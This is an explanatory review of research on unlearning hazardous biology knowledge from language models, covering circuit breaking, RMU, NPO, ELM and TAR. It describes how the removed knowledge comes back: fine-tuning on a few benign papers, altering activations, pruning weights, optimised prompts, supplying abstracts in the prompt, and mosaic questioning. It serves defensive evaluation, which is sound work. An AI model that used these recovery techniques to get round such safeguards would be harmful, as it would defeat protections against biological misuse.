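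In the example above, circuit breaking moved the virology token from (3, 4) to (−4, 3). Adding (7, 1) would restore it completely. Adding only half, (3.5, 0.5), gives (−0.5, 3.5), which has a cosine of about 0.71 with the original. A model trained only with circuit breaking might produce hazardous answers again after such a push. With LAT, the training would include pushes of this kind, and the weights would have to change until the pushes no longer worked.

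Latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs a model's activations during training, is a plausible way to prepare for tampering, since fine-tuning also changes a model's answers by shifting activations. But the benefit seems modest. O'Brien and colleagues cite Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) for a small gain in tamper resistance. In O'Brien and colleagues' own tests, circuit breaking did about as well with LAT as without it, though LAT tended to help against some prompt-based attacks.

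O'Brien and colleagues tested the kind of attack that LAT imitates. They searched for changes to the activations that would make a model answer 32 biology questions correctly, then tried the same changes on WMDP-Bio. Circuit breaking with LAT resisted this attack best when the model chose among four options, but models trained on filtered data did better when the researchers scored each answer separately.

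### Why forgetting cannot control what a user supplies

As Shumailov and colleagues illustrated with their tiger example, a user can put forgotten material back through the prompt. They call this "ununlearning". In their notation, M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning and x is a question on the forbidden subject. The user looks for a text p such that

M̂(p + x) ≈ M(x).

In the tiger example, x is a question about tigers and p is the line from the field guide. p need not contain the forbidden word. In another of the paper's examples, a developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data, and a user then describes a substance with the relevant properties under another name. A model that still knows enough chemistry and can reason may work out the rest.

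The argument is strong because it holds even after perfect unlearning, so a better algorithm would not help.

This argument could fail in two ways. The first is that the model may not understand p well enough to use it. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that models can't solve every task perfectly from a description, and they report no experiments on how much a user would have to supply. One sentence is enough to describe a tiger, but a difficult laboratory technique may need far more. This limit is not much reassurance, because developers are constantly trying to improve how well models understand text.

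The other option is to give up the usual definition of unlearning, which is that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the removed material. A model that has never seen a virology paper can still read one in its prompt, so a model that can't read one doesn't meet that definition. Shumailov and colleagues come close to asking for this kind of defence when they call for limits on a model's reasoning that hold whatever the prompt contains. Yoon and colleagues would class it as suppression, which is what a developer needs for hazardous text in the prompt.

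Shumailov and colleagues mainly recommend filtering inputs and outputs, but they expect this to have limits too. Whether a question is dangerous often depends on its context. A user can also split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts, ask them separately and combine the answers (a mosaic attack). Circuit breaking would probably miss many of these questions as well, because the model's activations on each part would look ordinary.

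Another option is to teach a model explicitly that certain subjects are off limits. The developer would have to foresee the harmful uses, and each refusal might reveal useful information. If a model refuses to explain how to make one chemical but explains another, a malicious user learns which is worth pursuing.

### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested the argument with 1,000 four-option biology questions. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write each question about a different abstract from the papers in WMDP-Bio's forget set. They wanted questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it.

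They also tried to avoid the flaws they had found in WMDP-Bio. In their instructions to Claude, they fixed which letter would be correct for each question and asked it to try not to make the correct answer the longest. Each question also had to make sense without mentioning the paper, so that they could use the same wording in the closed-book version.

They compared three kinds of model, all with 6.9 billion weights. The baseline had learned from unfiltered data. A second kind had learned from data without most of the hazardous biology. The third kind had learned from the filtered data and then received circuit breaking, with or without LAT. O'Brien and colleagues present the accuracies as a bar chart, and the pattern is clear:

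| Model | Without the abstract | With the abstract | With the abstract, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | Knows some answers | Does well | Does well |
| Filtered data | Close to guessing | Almost as good as the baseline | Does well |
| Filtered data and circuit breaking | Does badly | Still does badly | Defence fails |

The filtered models behaved as Shumailov and colleagues predicted. They had hardly any of the relevant knowledge in their weights, but a single paragraph in the prompt made up for nearly all of the missing knowledge. Among models of that size tested this way, these come about as close as any to never having seen the material.

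A small gap remains between the filtered models and the baseline. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models perform best when they combine what is in the prompt with what is in the weights. This is likely, because Claude was instructed to write challenging questions that required "solid background knowledge" even with the paper to hand. That requirement does not fit well with the aim of making the questions trivial for a non-expert. Missing background knowledge may therefore lower a model's performance more when the supplied text is harder to understand.

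In a second experiment with a similar result, O'Brien and colleagues put 16 other biology questions and their answers in the prompt before a question from WMDP-Bio. This raised the scores of filtered models more than those of models with circuit breaking. Models with both defences resisted it well. The solved questions are also a kind of supplied text, though they contain much less help than an abstract with the answer in it.

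### How a change to activations can block supplied text

A model computes its activations from all the text in its context, whether that text comes from a user, a search tool or the model's own unfinished answer. The activations at each token can depend on those at earlier tokens, so the model can use a passage at the beginning of a prompt when it processes a question at the end.

Suppose a user pastes in an abstract about a virus and asks a multiple-choice question about which mutation the researchers observed. A model trained on filtered data can still answer, even if it has no knowledge of the virus. It can match the question to the relevant sentence, find the name of the mutation there and choose the corresponding option. It learned this skill from millions of harmless documents, so filtering out the hazardous ones doesn't remove it.

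A model with circuit breaking starts to process the abstract in the same way. When the text reaches the layers with adapters, the adapters respond to the features it shares with the forget set and turn its activations away from their usual direction. The later layers learned to work with the usual activations, so they can't use the altered ones properly. The name of the mutation is still in the prompt when the model chooses an option, but the model can no longer use it. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as breaking the model when it begins to "think" about the subject.

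Zou and colleagues had observed this mechanism a year earlier. They started a circuit-broken Llama-3's reply with the opening words of a dangerous recipe, then compared its activations with those of the original model. The activations differed little at layer 5, which comes before the first layer where they applied the loss. From layer 10 on, the cosine similarity dropped sharply while the model was still reading the supplied words. The activations often grew much longer as well, although the loss doesn't require this. With another prompt, on Mistral, the activations changed only after the model had started to write, so the defence does not always act at the reading stage.

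Zou and colleagues applied the forget loss to the user's words as well as the model's answers. This probably helps, because applying it only to answers would have trained the adapters less directly to react to a passage in the prompt.

The open-book result also suggests that circuit breaking doesn't depend on the model's knowledge of the subject. These models had learned from filtered data, so they had little hazardous knowledge to suppress. The adapters only had to recognise the kind of text, which is much easier than understanding it.

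### Fine-tuning first, then the passage

In the last part of the test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts. None of the defences worked, including the combination of filtered data, circuit breaking and LAT.

Data filtering and circuit breaking cover each other's weaknesses only while both are in place. Fine-tuning quickly disables circuit breaking, leaving a filtered model that can get the information it lacks from the abstract in its prompt. The attacker can then skip training the model on the biology, which is the slow part of attacking a filtered model. Even benign fine-tuning disables circuit breaking, so ordinary text might be enough to remove it.

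Filtered models withstood thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning when they had to answer from memory. An attacker who also has a relevant document needs only enough steps to remove circuit breaking, which is far fewer. Any reported figure for tamper resistance should therefore specify what the attacker can put in the prompt as well as how long they can fine-tune the model.

Circuit breaking is harder to remove from a closed model, because someone who can only write prompts can't carry out the first stage. It would therefore keep protecting against hazardous text in the prompt, at least as far as the test shows. A customer with access to a fine-tuning service might still be able to remove it.

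### How far the result reaches

The finding that models can answer from an abstract about a subject they have little knowledge of probably applies widely. The models in the experiment were weak by the standards of the time. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on 550 billion tokens, stopped when the baseline passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, and did not fine-tune them to follow instructions. Larger models should be able to use such an abstract more easily.

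Circuit breaking is less certain to succeed in a model trained on unfiltered data, because O'Brien and colleagues report its open-book results only in combination with filtered data. A model that had learned the biology in pretraining could get the answer from either its weights or the prompt, and circuit breaking would have to block both.

The supplied abstracts were also easy for circuit breaking to catch. They came from the collection that researchers normally use as the forget set for biology, so they must have closely resembled the text used to train the circuit breaking. A real search tool might return a news story, a lecture transcript or a forum post. O'Brien and colleagues worried about this problem when they built their data filter, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles to give the filter more varied examples.

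Some evidence suggests that the similarity matters. Zou and colleagues divided their harmful text into six categories, trained a separate model on each and attacked it with requests from all six. Each model was strongly protected against requests from its own category, and its protection against the others depended largely on how similar they were to that category. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities protected against more kinds of request than training on cybercrime alone.

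As with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice score near 25% doesn't show what the model would write if it could answer freely. A high score shows that a model can find a fact in a paragraph, but not that it can combine ten papers, notice that two of them disagree and turn the result into a workable plan.

All the abstracts were about hazardous subjects, so the test can't show whether circuit breaking also stops a model from using harmless biology text in its prompt. Scores on general biology questions changed little, but those questions don't include a passage to read. A doctor who pastes in a paper on vaccine design might find that the model can't summarise it. That would be a serious drawback, since reading documents is a main use of models.

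The test also gave the model exactly the right abstract each time. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to a search tool with perfect retrieval, where nothing is irrelevant, misleading or contradictory. In practice someone has to find the document first. The models in this test never had to search, so it doesn't show whether unlearning makes a model worse at searching, as Casper and colleagues suggested it might. However, O'Brien and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues (2025), who found that models often behave less safely once they have retrieval tools.

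A more basic objection, which O'Brien and colleagues accept, is that people can read search results without a model. Their own questions illustrate this, since they were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract. The objection is strong when someone only needs to look up a fact, but weaker when someone has fifty technical papers and doesn't understand any of them, because a capable model would help most with explaining and combining difficult material. The open-book test provides little evidence about this second situation, which is the more worrying one.

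### Choosing what a closed model may read

A model that lacks hazardous knowledge but can use it when it appears in the prompt may be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training such a model on filtered data and connecting it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. Li and colleagues proposed a similar two-tier system for RMU, but here the company would need only one model and could control access through the database. Other users could still paste in hazardous documents, so the company would have to filter their prompts or add circuit breaking. Because circuit breaking consists of separate adapters, the company could in principle leave them off for trusted users.

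A company could also monitor the activations without changing them. Zou and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise harmful activations and stopped the model when one detected them. Averaged over five settings, the better classifier reduced the success rate of attacks on Mistral from 80.6% to 14.3%, compared with 11.2% for circuit breaking. On Llama-3, it reduced the rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breaking. The attackers didn't know about the classifier, so a determined opponent would be a harder test. But a classifier doesn't change how the model reads its prompt, and it lets the company show a clear refusal instead of gibberish. However, anyone with the weights could run the model without it.

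## Whether unlearning erases knowledge or hides it

After unlearning, a model can get the same failing score on WMDP-Bio whether it has lost the biological knowledge or still has it in its weights but cannot use it.

In 2024 two groups of researchers tested whether unlearned answers were still in a model's weights by retraining it while restricting what it could learn. The restriction was needed because a model fine-tuned on virology papers, for example, could learn the answers afresh from them. If the model gave answers that the training could not have taught it, they must already have been in the weights. Both groups found that most of the lost accuracy came back.

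### Refusal training by DPO, and unlearning by NPO

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues asked whether unlearning differs fundamentally from training a model to refuse. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B: the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, one trained to refuse, and one trained with a different unlearning method.

They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) for the refusal training, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. A language model wrote the questions from the papers in WMDP's collections. For a hazardous question, the preferred response was one of 80 stock refusals and the rejected one was the correct answer. For a question about harmless biology, the preferred response was the correct answer.

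Let r be the probability of a response under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model. For hazardous questions the loss is

L_DPO = average of (1/β) · log(1 + (r_answer / r_refusal)^β),

where β controls how far the model may drift from the original. Both ratios start at 1, so with β = 1 the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. If the refusal becomes nine times as probable and the answer stays exactly as probable as before, the loss falls to about 0.11. DPO can therefore get most of the way by promoting the refusal, without making the model any less likely to produce the answer.

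Negative preference optimisation (NPO) has no preferred response:

L_NPO = average of (2/β) · log(1 + r_answer^β).

The NPO loss falls only when the answer becomes less probable. Gradient ascent, an older and cruder method, also makes the answer less probable, by running ordinary training in reverse. Each tenfold cut in the answer's probability lowers the gradient ascent loss by 2.3, so the loss never levels off and training can wreck the model. With NPO and β = 1, the first tenfold cut lowers the loss from 1.39 to 0.19, and the second only from 0.19 to 0.02. Łucki and colleagues used β = 0.05, which makes the loss level off much more gradually, and found that NPO alone still ruined the model. They added a second loss term that trained the model on harmless questions and ordinary conversations.

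### Ten harmless papers

Łucki and colleagues consider unlearning to have failed if anyone can recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that has little or nothing to do with the removed knowledge. In their best-known result, which is of the second kind, they fine-tuned the RMU model on ten papers from the harmless biology collection that comes with WMDP. After about 30 training steps, its WMDP-Bio score rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, close to the original model's 64.4%, and its MMLU score fell by less than two points.

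The model therefore correctly answered roughly 400 more questions about dangerous pathogens than before. Ten papers on other subjects could not have contained those answers.

The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, in per cent, under this attack and several others.

| Test | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as released | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from an internal layer | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
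| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | – | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | – | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Adding an optimised text to the prompt | – | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | – | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Altering activations only | – | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

The last row is the clearest evidence against RMU. The attack left the weights unchanged, so the model can't have learned anything, yet it scored slightly higher than the original model. This attack used the original model for comparison, but a version that used only the unlearned model still reached 54.6%, far above guessing. Deleting 0.9% of the weights also raised RMU's score to 54.0%, and the deletion is unlikely to have taught the model any virology.

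RMU did best when the researchers tried to read answers directly from the model's internal layers. Li and colleagues had got a similar result with their probes and taken it as a sign that RMU does more than hide information superficially. But the other rows show that a model can pass this kind of test with nearly all of the knowledge still in its weights. Resisting a prompt-based attack doesn't show that the knowledge is gone either. Li and colleagues' GCG search had failed against RMU, but a version adapted to unlearning found a text that worked across the whole benchmark.

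In every row except the one for internal layers, the RMU model revealed more knowledge than the refusal-trained model. NPO was more resistant, and Łucki and colleagues saw "signs of deep unlearning" in it. However, NPO lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, compared with one for RMU, and fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the WMDP-Bio score for all three methods.

Later experiments reached similar results with training data even further from the forgotten subject. Dang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on WMDP's biology texts brought back forgotten knowledge of cybersecurity, and vice versa. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined directly whether knowledge survives unlearning, using networks so small that researchers can read which concepts the weights encode. It reports that traces of an "erased" concept remained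 and that the concept could return after training on unrelated ones.

### Testing on facts left out of the retraining

Ten papers are too few to teach a model much, but they may also be too few to bring the knowledge back. A thousand might succeed where ten fail, but it is harder to be sure that none of the thousand contains an answer. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that allows much more training.

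They began with a definition of removal. Take a question that nobody could answer by general reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. Imagine a world in which it was 1949, where the same developer trains a model on that world's documents and then unlearns the fact. If unlearning really removes the information, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two worlds a model came from. In symbols,

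I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning method, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by splitting the facts. Suppose a model knows the years in which a hundred lighthouses opened, and a developer unlearns all hundred. A tester then retrains the model on only 80 of the dates, because a model retrained on all hundred might just have memorised them again. The tester asks about the other 20, offering four years to choose from each time.

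A model with no memory of the dates would get about five of the 20 right. If it gets 17, the dates were still in its weights, since one lighthouse's opening year can't be worked out from another's. The retraining undid whatever was stopping the model from giving lighthouse dates in general, rather than supplying the 20 dates.

The argument fails if the facts depend on each other. If the lighthouses had opened in order from north to south, a model could work out a missing date from the dates of neighbouring lighthouses. Deeb and Roger therefore removed questions from WMDP that overlapped or tested a skill. They also used a set of twentieth-century events and their years, and MMLU subjects sorted into groups with little in common. For each dataset, they made the model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They used plain sentences for unlearning but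 multiple-choice questions for retraining, so the model could not pass by repeating a sentence from the unlearning data.

They tested RMU, gradient difference (which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set), and training on wrong answers. The main model was Llama 3 8B, and they allowed each method to lower accuracy on the retain set by up to 5%. In every case, retraining brought the unlearned model to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

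The 88% recovery rate partly reflects guessing, because a model with no knowledge would still get a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 60% after retraining, an unlearned model would need to score 53% for a recovery rate of 88%, but a model that only guessed would already have a recovery rate of 42%. Counting only the accuracy above guessing, a score of 53% is a recovery of 80%, which is still most of the knowledge.

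Deeb and Roger also checked that the test gives the right answer in cases where they knew the truth. They invented people with random birthdays, took a model that had never seen any of them, and retrained it on some of the dates. Its best score on the rest was 31.2%, not far above guessing. They then built a model with hidden knowledge. They taught it birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some of them, so the first half still held every date. The model scored 35% on the suppressed birthdays, and 83% after retraining on others.

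However, when Deeb and Roger added the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them, two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, though the rate for RMU was still high. They suspect that knowledge from a short fine-tuning run is shallow and easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Tests that use invented facts, as many unlearning benchmarks do, may therefore make a method look more thorough than it would be on real virology.

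### When the knowledge does not come back

Newer methods can do well on the held-out test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* applied it to a filtered set of WMDP-Bio questions, on which the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.0%. After unlearning with RMU, the model scored 26.7%, and retraining on the other facts raised this to 49.8%. With the best combination of newer techniques, retraining raised the score only from 22.8% to 26.4%. That combination lowered MMLU by less than a point, while RMU in this experiment lowered it by almost 20 points. One component of the combination comes from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, which reports strong resistance even after 100 passes through the retraining facts.

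These results also strengthen the case against RMU. If the retraining facts gave away the held-out answers, the newer methods would have failed too.

However, a low score after retraining is much weaker evidence that knowledge was erased than a high score is that it was hidden. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some facts, such as some of the lighthouse dates, would leave the others hidden.

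*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) gives a small example of a recovery test failing to detect knowledge that a model still has. The experiment suppressed a secret text in a model and then fine-tuned the model on background text from the same field. Over 50 steps, the probability that the model would produce the secret never rose above 0.3%. Yet a probe of the model's internals still detected the secret perfectly, and a single step of training on the secret itself brought it back.

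Knowledge can also fail to return because the unlearning broke the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), three badly damaged versions of Llama-3.1-8B regained at most 1.2 percentage points under a relearning attack. This isn't evidence of resistance, because the models had lost their general abilities along with the hazardous knowledge. With the same attack budget, an RMU version of Zephyr-7B started near guessing level and gained about 28 points.

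### Whether the test supplies the answers

The opposite worry is that a recovery test may teach the model information that researchers then mistake for knowledge it had retained. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that this happens in practice. The researchers were from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

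Their first experiment used a benchmark about 200 invented authors. They chose Phi-1.5, a small model released before the benchmark existed, so it could not have known anything about these authors. Fine-tuning it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions significantly raised its accuracy on held-out questions. Since the model had no forgotten knowledge to recover, some pattern shared by the questions must have helped it.

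O'Brien and colleagues used the longest-answer trick and the tests without questions to show that WMDP-Bio has patterns of this kind too. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions could in principle raise a model's score from chance level to around 50% without any knowledge of biology.

Their second argument is that the optimised text Łucki and colleagues added to the prompt was just long enough to contain the answers. The text was 100 tokens long, and each token was one of about 32,000, so it could carry about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits of information. Specifying the right option for 55% of roughly 1,300 questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

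This argument is weaker because it shows only that the text had room for the answers. The search that produced the text used six questions and had no access to the answers to the rest. Feng and colleagues support the argument with another experiment. They trained a small Llama model on the whole of WMDP-Bio until it had memorised the test, then used that model and seven of the questions to optimise a text. The text raised the ordinary version's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. Seven questions are again too few to carry the answers to the others, so the text more likely helped the model exploit patterns in the options or make better use of knowledge it already had. Either way, the result shows that a higher score under an optimised prompt does not prove that knowledge was suppressed.

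Their third argument is that the result depends on how the tester reads the model's answer. With the optimised prompt, the RMU model scored 53.9% by the usual method, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. It scored 26.3% when Feng and colleagues checked the text it wrote. Fine-tuning attacks showed a similar gap, particularly for NPO. The models' scores recovered when the tester compared the probabilities of the letters, but not those of the full answers.

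The format of the training text also matters. Feng and colleagues found that a model usually needs fewer examples to recover when the examples have the same format as the unlearning data, for instance if both are multiple-choice questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that similar sentence structure matters more than a similar subject. An evaluator who chooses the wrong format could therefore conclude that a method is robust when it isn't.

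Feng and colleagues say that RMU recovered to 62.4% with five retain-set examples, but Łucki and colleagues got that figure with five forget-set examples. The mistake makes little difference to the argument, because ten retain-set examples gave 61.6%.

They recommend that evaluators limit and report how much information a test could add, and that they test models in the ways people will use them, including with questions that require a written answer.

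### Reading the recovered answers

A small project in 2026 did look at what recovered models write. The experimenter fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to virology. The original model had scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio. ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU are variants of RMU and NPO, and IDK-AP teaches a model to say that it doesn't know. The table gives accuracy before and after the mathematics training, in per cent.

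| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 → 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 → 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 → 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |

The model unlearned with RMU regained nearly all of its lost accuracy. The one unlearned with gradient difference also seems to have recovered well, but its MMLU score rose 30 points from the level of guessing, so the mathematics training probably repaired a broken model and improved it at everything. Its recovery therefore doesn't show that unlearning had specifically hidden the biology knowledge, though that knowledge must still have been there to return.

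The result for RMU is stronger than expected, given that Dang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back. The difference may be because GSM8K, unlike Wikipedia, consists of questions and answers, as WMDP does.

The experimenter also altered the activations of the RMU and ILU-RMU models without changing their weights, which raised their scores to 53.9% and 57.9%. The experimenter then had the models write out answers to the questions they newly got right, and sorted the responses by hand. For RMU, 40% contained reasoning that supported the correct answer. In 23% the model picked the right option but its text did not support the choice, and in 37% it contradicted itself or was incoherent. For ILU-RMU, 47% looked genuine. A smaller check of the models with mathematics training showed a similar pattern.

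The comparison group suggests that the recovery was not mostly illusory. The experimenter also read answers to questions that the same models had got right all along. Only 63% of these answers looked genuine for RMU and 60% for ILU-RMU. The RMU model contradicted itself in 37% of them, the same rate as in the recovered answers, while the original Llama did so in about 7%. Most of the contradictions therefore came from damage that the unlearning had done to the model's writing and the attack had not repaired. The samples were small, and one person's judgement of what counts as genuine reasoning is a rough measure.

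### Which conclusions survive

The conclusion that RMU leaves most of the knowledge in the weights holds despite all these objections. In Łucki and colleagues' main test of RMU, the ten training examples were ordinary papers rather than multiple-choice questions, so they could not have taught the model to exploit the answer options. The model's score of 61.6% after this training is also higher than any known score from the answer options alone. The activation attack added nothing to the weights, and the mathematics problems contained no biology. It is hard to think of a single flaw that would explain all three results.

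O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models provide a further check, which Feng and colleagues' objection makes necessary. These models withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology. They were weaker than Zephyr-7B, so the comparison is not exact, but a model that truly lacked the knowledge would be unlikely to regain it from ten harmless papers.

The case against NPO is weaker. Łucki and colleagues trained their NPO and DPO models on multiple-choice questions, and most of NPO's recovered scores are between 40% and 53%, a range a model could reach by exploiting the answer options. When Feng and colleagues scored full answers instead of letters, NPO models did not recover in the same way. Deeb and Roger's result for gradient difference is better evidence about this family of methods. The answers in their set of historical events are years, so picking the longest answer doesn't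 help, and accuracy still recovered.

Some newer methods have passed the held-out test that RMU failed, so the broader claim that unlearning can only hide knowledge does not hold. However, an attack that nobody has tried yet may still recover the knowledge.

It is also unclear how much practical help a recovered model could give. Choosing the right letter shows that the weights contain information about the answer, but someone misusing the model would need it to write a correct and coherent explanation. These experiments hardly measured that, apart from the small samples in the 2026 project.

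## Eight unlearning methods under eleven attacks

The studies by Łucki and colleagues and by Deeb and Roger each tested only about three defences, with different attacks and mostly on different models, so it is hard to tell from their results which method holds up best. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested the resulting models with eleven attacks. Fine-tuning restored most of the lost biology knowledge for every method except TAR, whose model could barely write.

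Fine-tuning nearly always recovered at least as much unlearned knowledge as the best prompt did, so it is a useful test even for models whose weights are private.

### The eight methods

| Method | What the training does |
|---|---|
| Gradient difference (GradDiff) | Makes the model worse at predicting forget-set text while keeping it good at predicting retain-set text |
| RMU | Pushes activations on forget-set text towards a random direction |
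| RMU + LAT | Does the same while a simulated attack on the activations tries to undo it |
| Representation noising (RepNoise) | Makes activations on forget-set text resemble random noise |
| Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) | Teaches the model to continue forget-set text as a novice would |
| Circuit breaking | Turns activations on forget-set text away from their original direction |
| TAR | Trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks |
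| PullBack & proJect (PB&J) | Finds projections of the activations that do the most damage on the forget set and the least elsewhere |

GradDiff is the simplest. In the form given in *SIMU* (2025), its loss is the average prediction loss on the retain set minus the average prediction loss on the forget set.

RepNoise adds a third term, which measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise:

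L = L_retain − β·L_forget + α·L_noise

The extra term is there because a model can become bad at producing harmful text while its earlier layers still contain the information needed to produce it. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) designed RepNoise to withstand fine-tuning, and it did so in their own tests, described in *Representation Noising*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 harmful questions and answers at three learning rates. The unprotected model's harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's score stayed at 0.12 or 0.13.

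ELM revives the idea behind CUT, RMU's predecessor, of turning an expert into a novice. CUT tried to do this by moving activations, whereas ELM sets a target for the probability of each next token. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, define the target as

P_new(token) ∝ P(token) · [P(token | novice) / P(token | expert)]^η,

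where the two conditional probabilities come from the original model after an introduction that casts the writer as a novice or as an expert. Suppose the original model gives the name of a certain mutation a probability of 0.2, which falls to 0.1 after the novice introduction and rises to 0.4 after the expert one. With η = 1, the target is 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.05, before rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Since the target is a distribution over ordinary words, the model should still write readable text about the forbidden subject, which RMU often fails to do.

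For each method, Che and colleagues saved eight copies of the model at even intervals during training. They added a TAR model released by its developers, for a total of 65 models ranging from lightly to thoroughly unlearned.

### The unlearning score

A method can reach a low score on WMDP-Bio by ruining the model, so Che and colleagues combined forgetting and usefulness in one number:

score = [(W − W′) − (U − U′)] / (W − 0.25)

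W is accuracy on WMDP-Bio and U is general usefulness. The prime marks the unlearned model, and 0.25 is the accuracy of guessing. The original model scores 0, and a model scores 1 if its WMDP-Bio accuracy falls to the level of guessing and its general usefulness stays the same. Usefulness is a weighted average of scores on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and AGIEval, and on MT-Bench, which grades written replies and whose scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. MT-Bench counts for half because it is the only one of the three that tests fluency.

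The original model scored 0.64 on MMLU, 0.41 on AGIEval and 0.78 on MT-Bench, so U = 0.16 + 0.10 + 0.39 ≈ 0.65. After circuit breaking, the three scores were 0.61, 0.44 and 0.76, and U′ was about 0.64. Usefulness therefore fell by 0.01, while WMDP-Bio accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.26. The unlearning score is

(0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.43 / 0.45 ≈ 0.96.

TAR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy nearly as much, to 0.28. But its MMLU score was 0.54, its AGIEval score 0.31 and its MT-Bench score only 0.12, so usefulness fell by 0.38:

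(0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45 = 0.04 / 0.45 ≈ 0.09.

Almost all of that loss is in writing ability. TAR would have scored a respectable 0.71 if usefulness had been measured by MMLU alone. A developer who tests an unlearned model only with multiple-choice questions could easily miss that it no longer writes coherent sentences.

### What the attacks recovered

Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. Three were automated searches for a text that raises accuracy, one had a second language model propose the text, and one was a short introduction written by hand. The other six were kinds of tampering:

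- altering the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens
- altering the activations at an early layer
- pruning, which here meant deleting the 15% of weights that seemed least important
- benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with LoRA
- fine-tuning on biology papers with LoRA
- fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers

Each attack had to work on any question, so that it could not succeed by forcing a particular answer.

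For each method, the table gives results for the saved copy with the highest unlearning score. Accuracy is the fraction of WMDP-Bio questions answered correctly.

| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering | MT-Bench before attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
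| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU + LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Prompts had little effect on most of the methods. They raised scores by only two points for circuit breaking and by 14 for ELM, the worst affected. Some of these gains may not reflect hidden knowledge, since the best prompt also raised the original model's score by five points.

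Tampering was far more effective. All six methods that left the model able to write lost more than 30 points of protection, and ELM's model ended up scoring slightly higher than the original model had at the start. The unlearning score was a poor predictor of which methods would withstand tampering. Circuit breaking and ELM had the highest scores, but RMU lost less protection than either.

RMU's score of 0.57 is weak evidence of recovered biology knowledge on its own, because O'Brien and colleagues found that models can score 50% to 55% on this test without seeing the questions. But Łucki and colleagues had already shown by other means that RMU leaves the knowledge in place. Adding LAT to RMU didn't help here, since accuracy after tampering was higher with LAT than without it.

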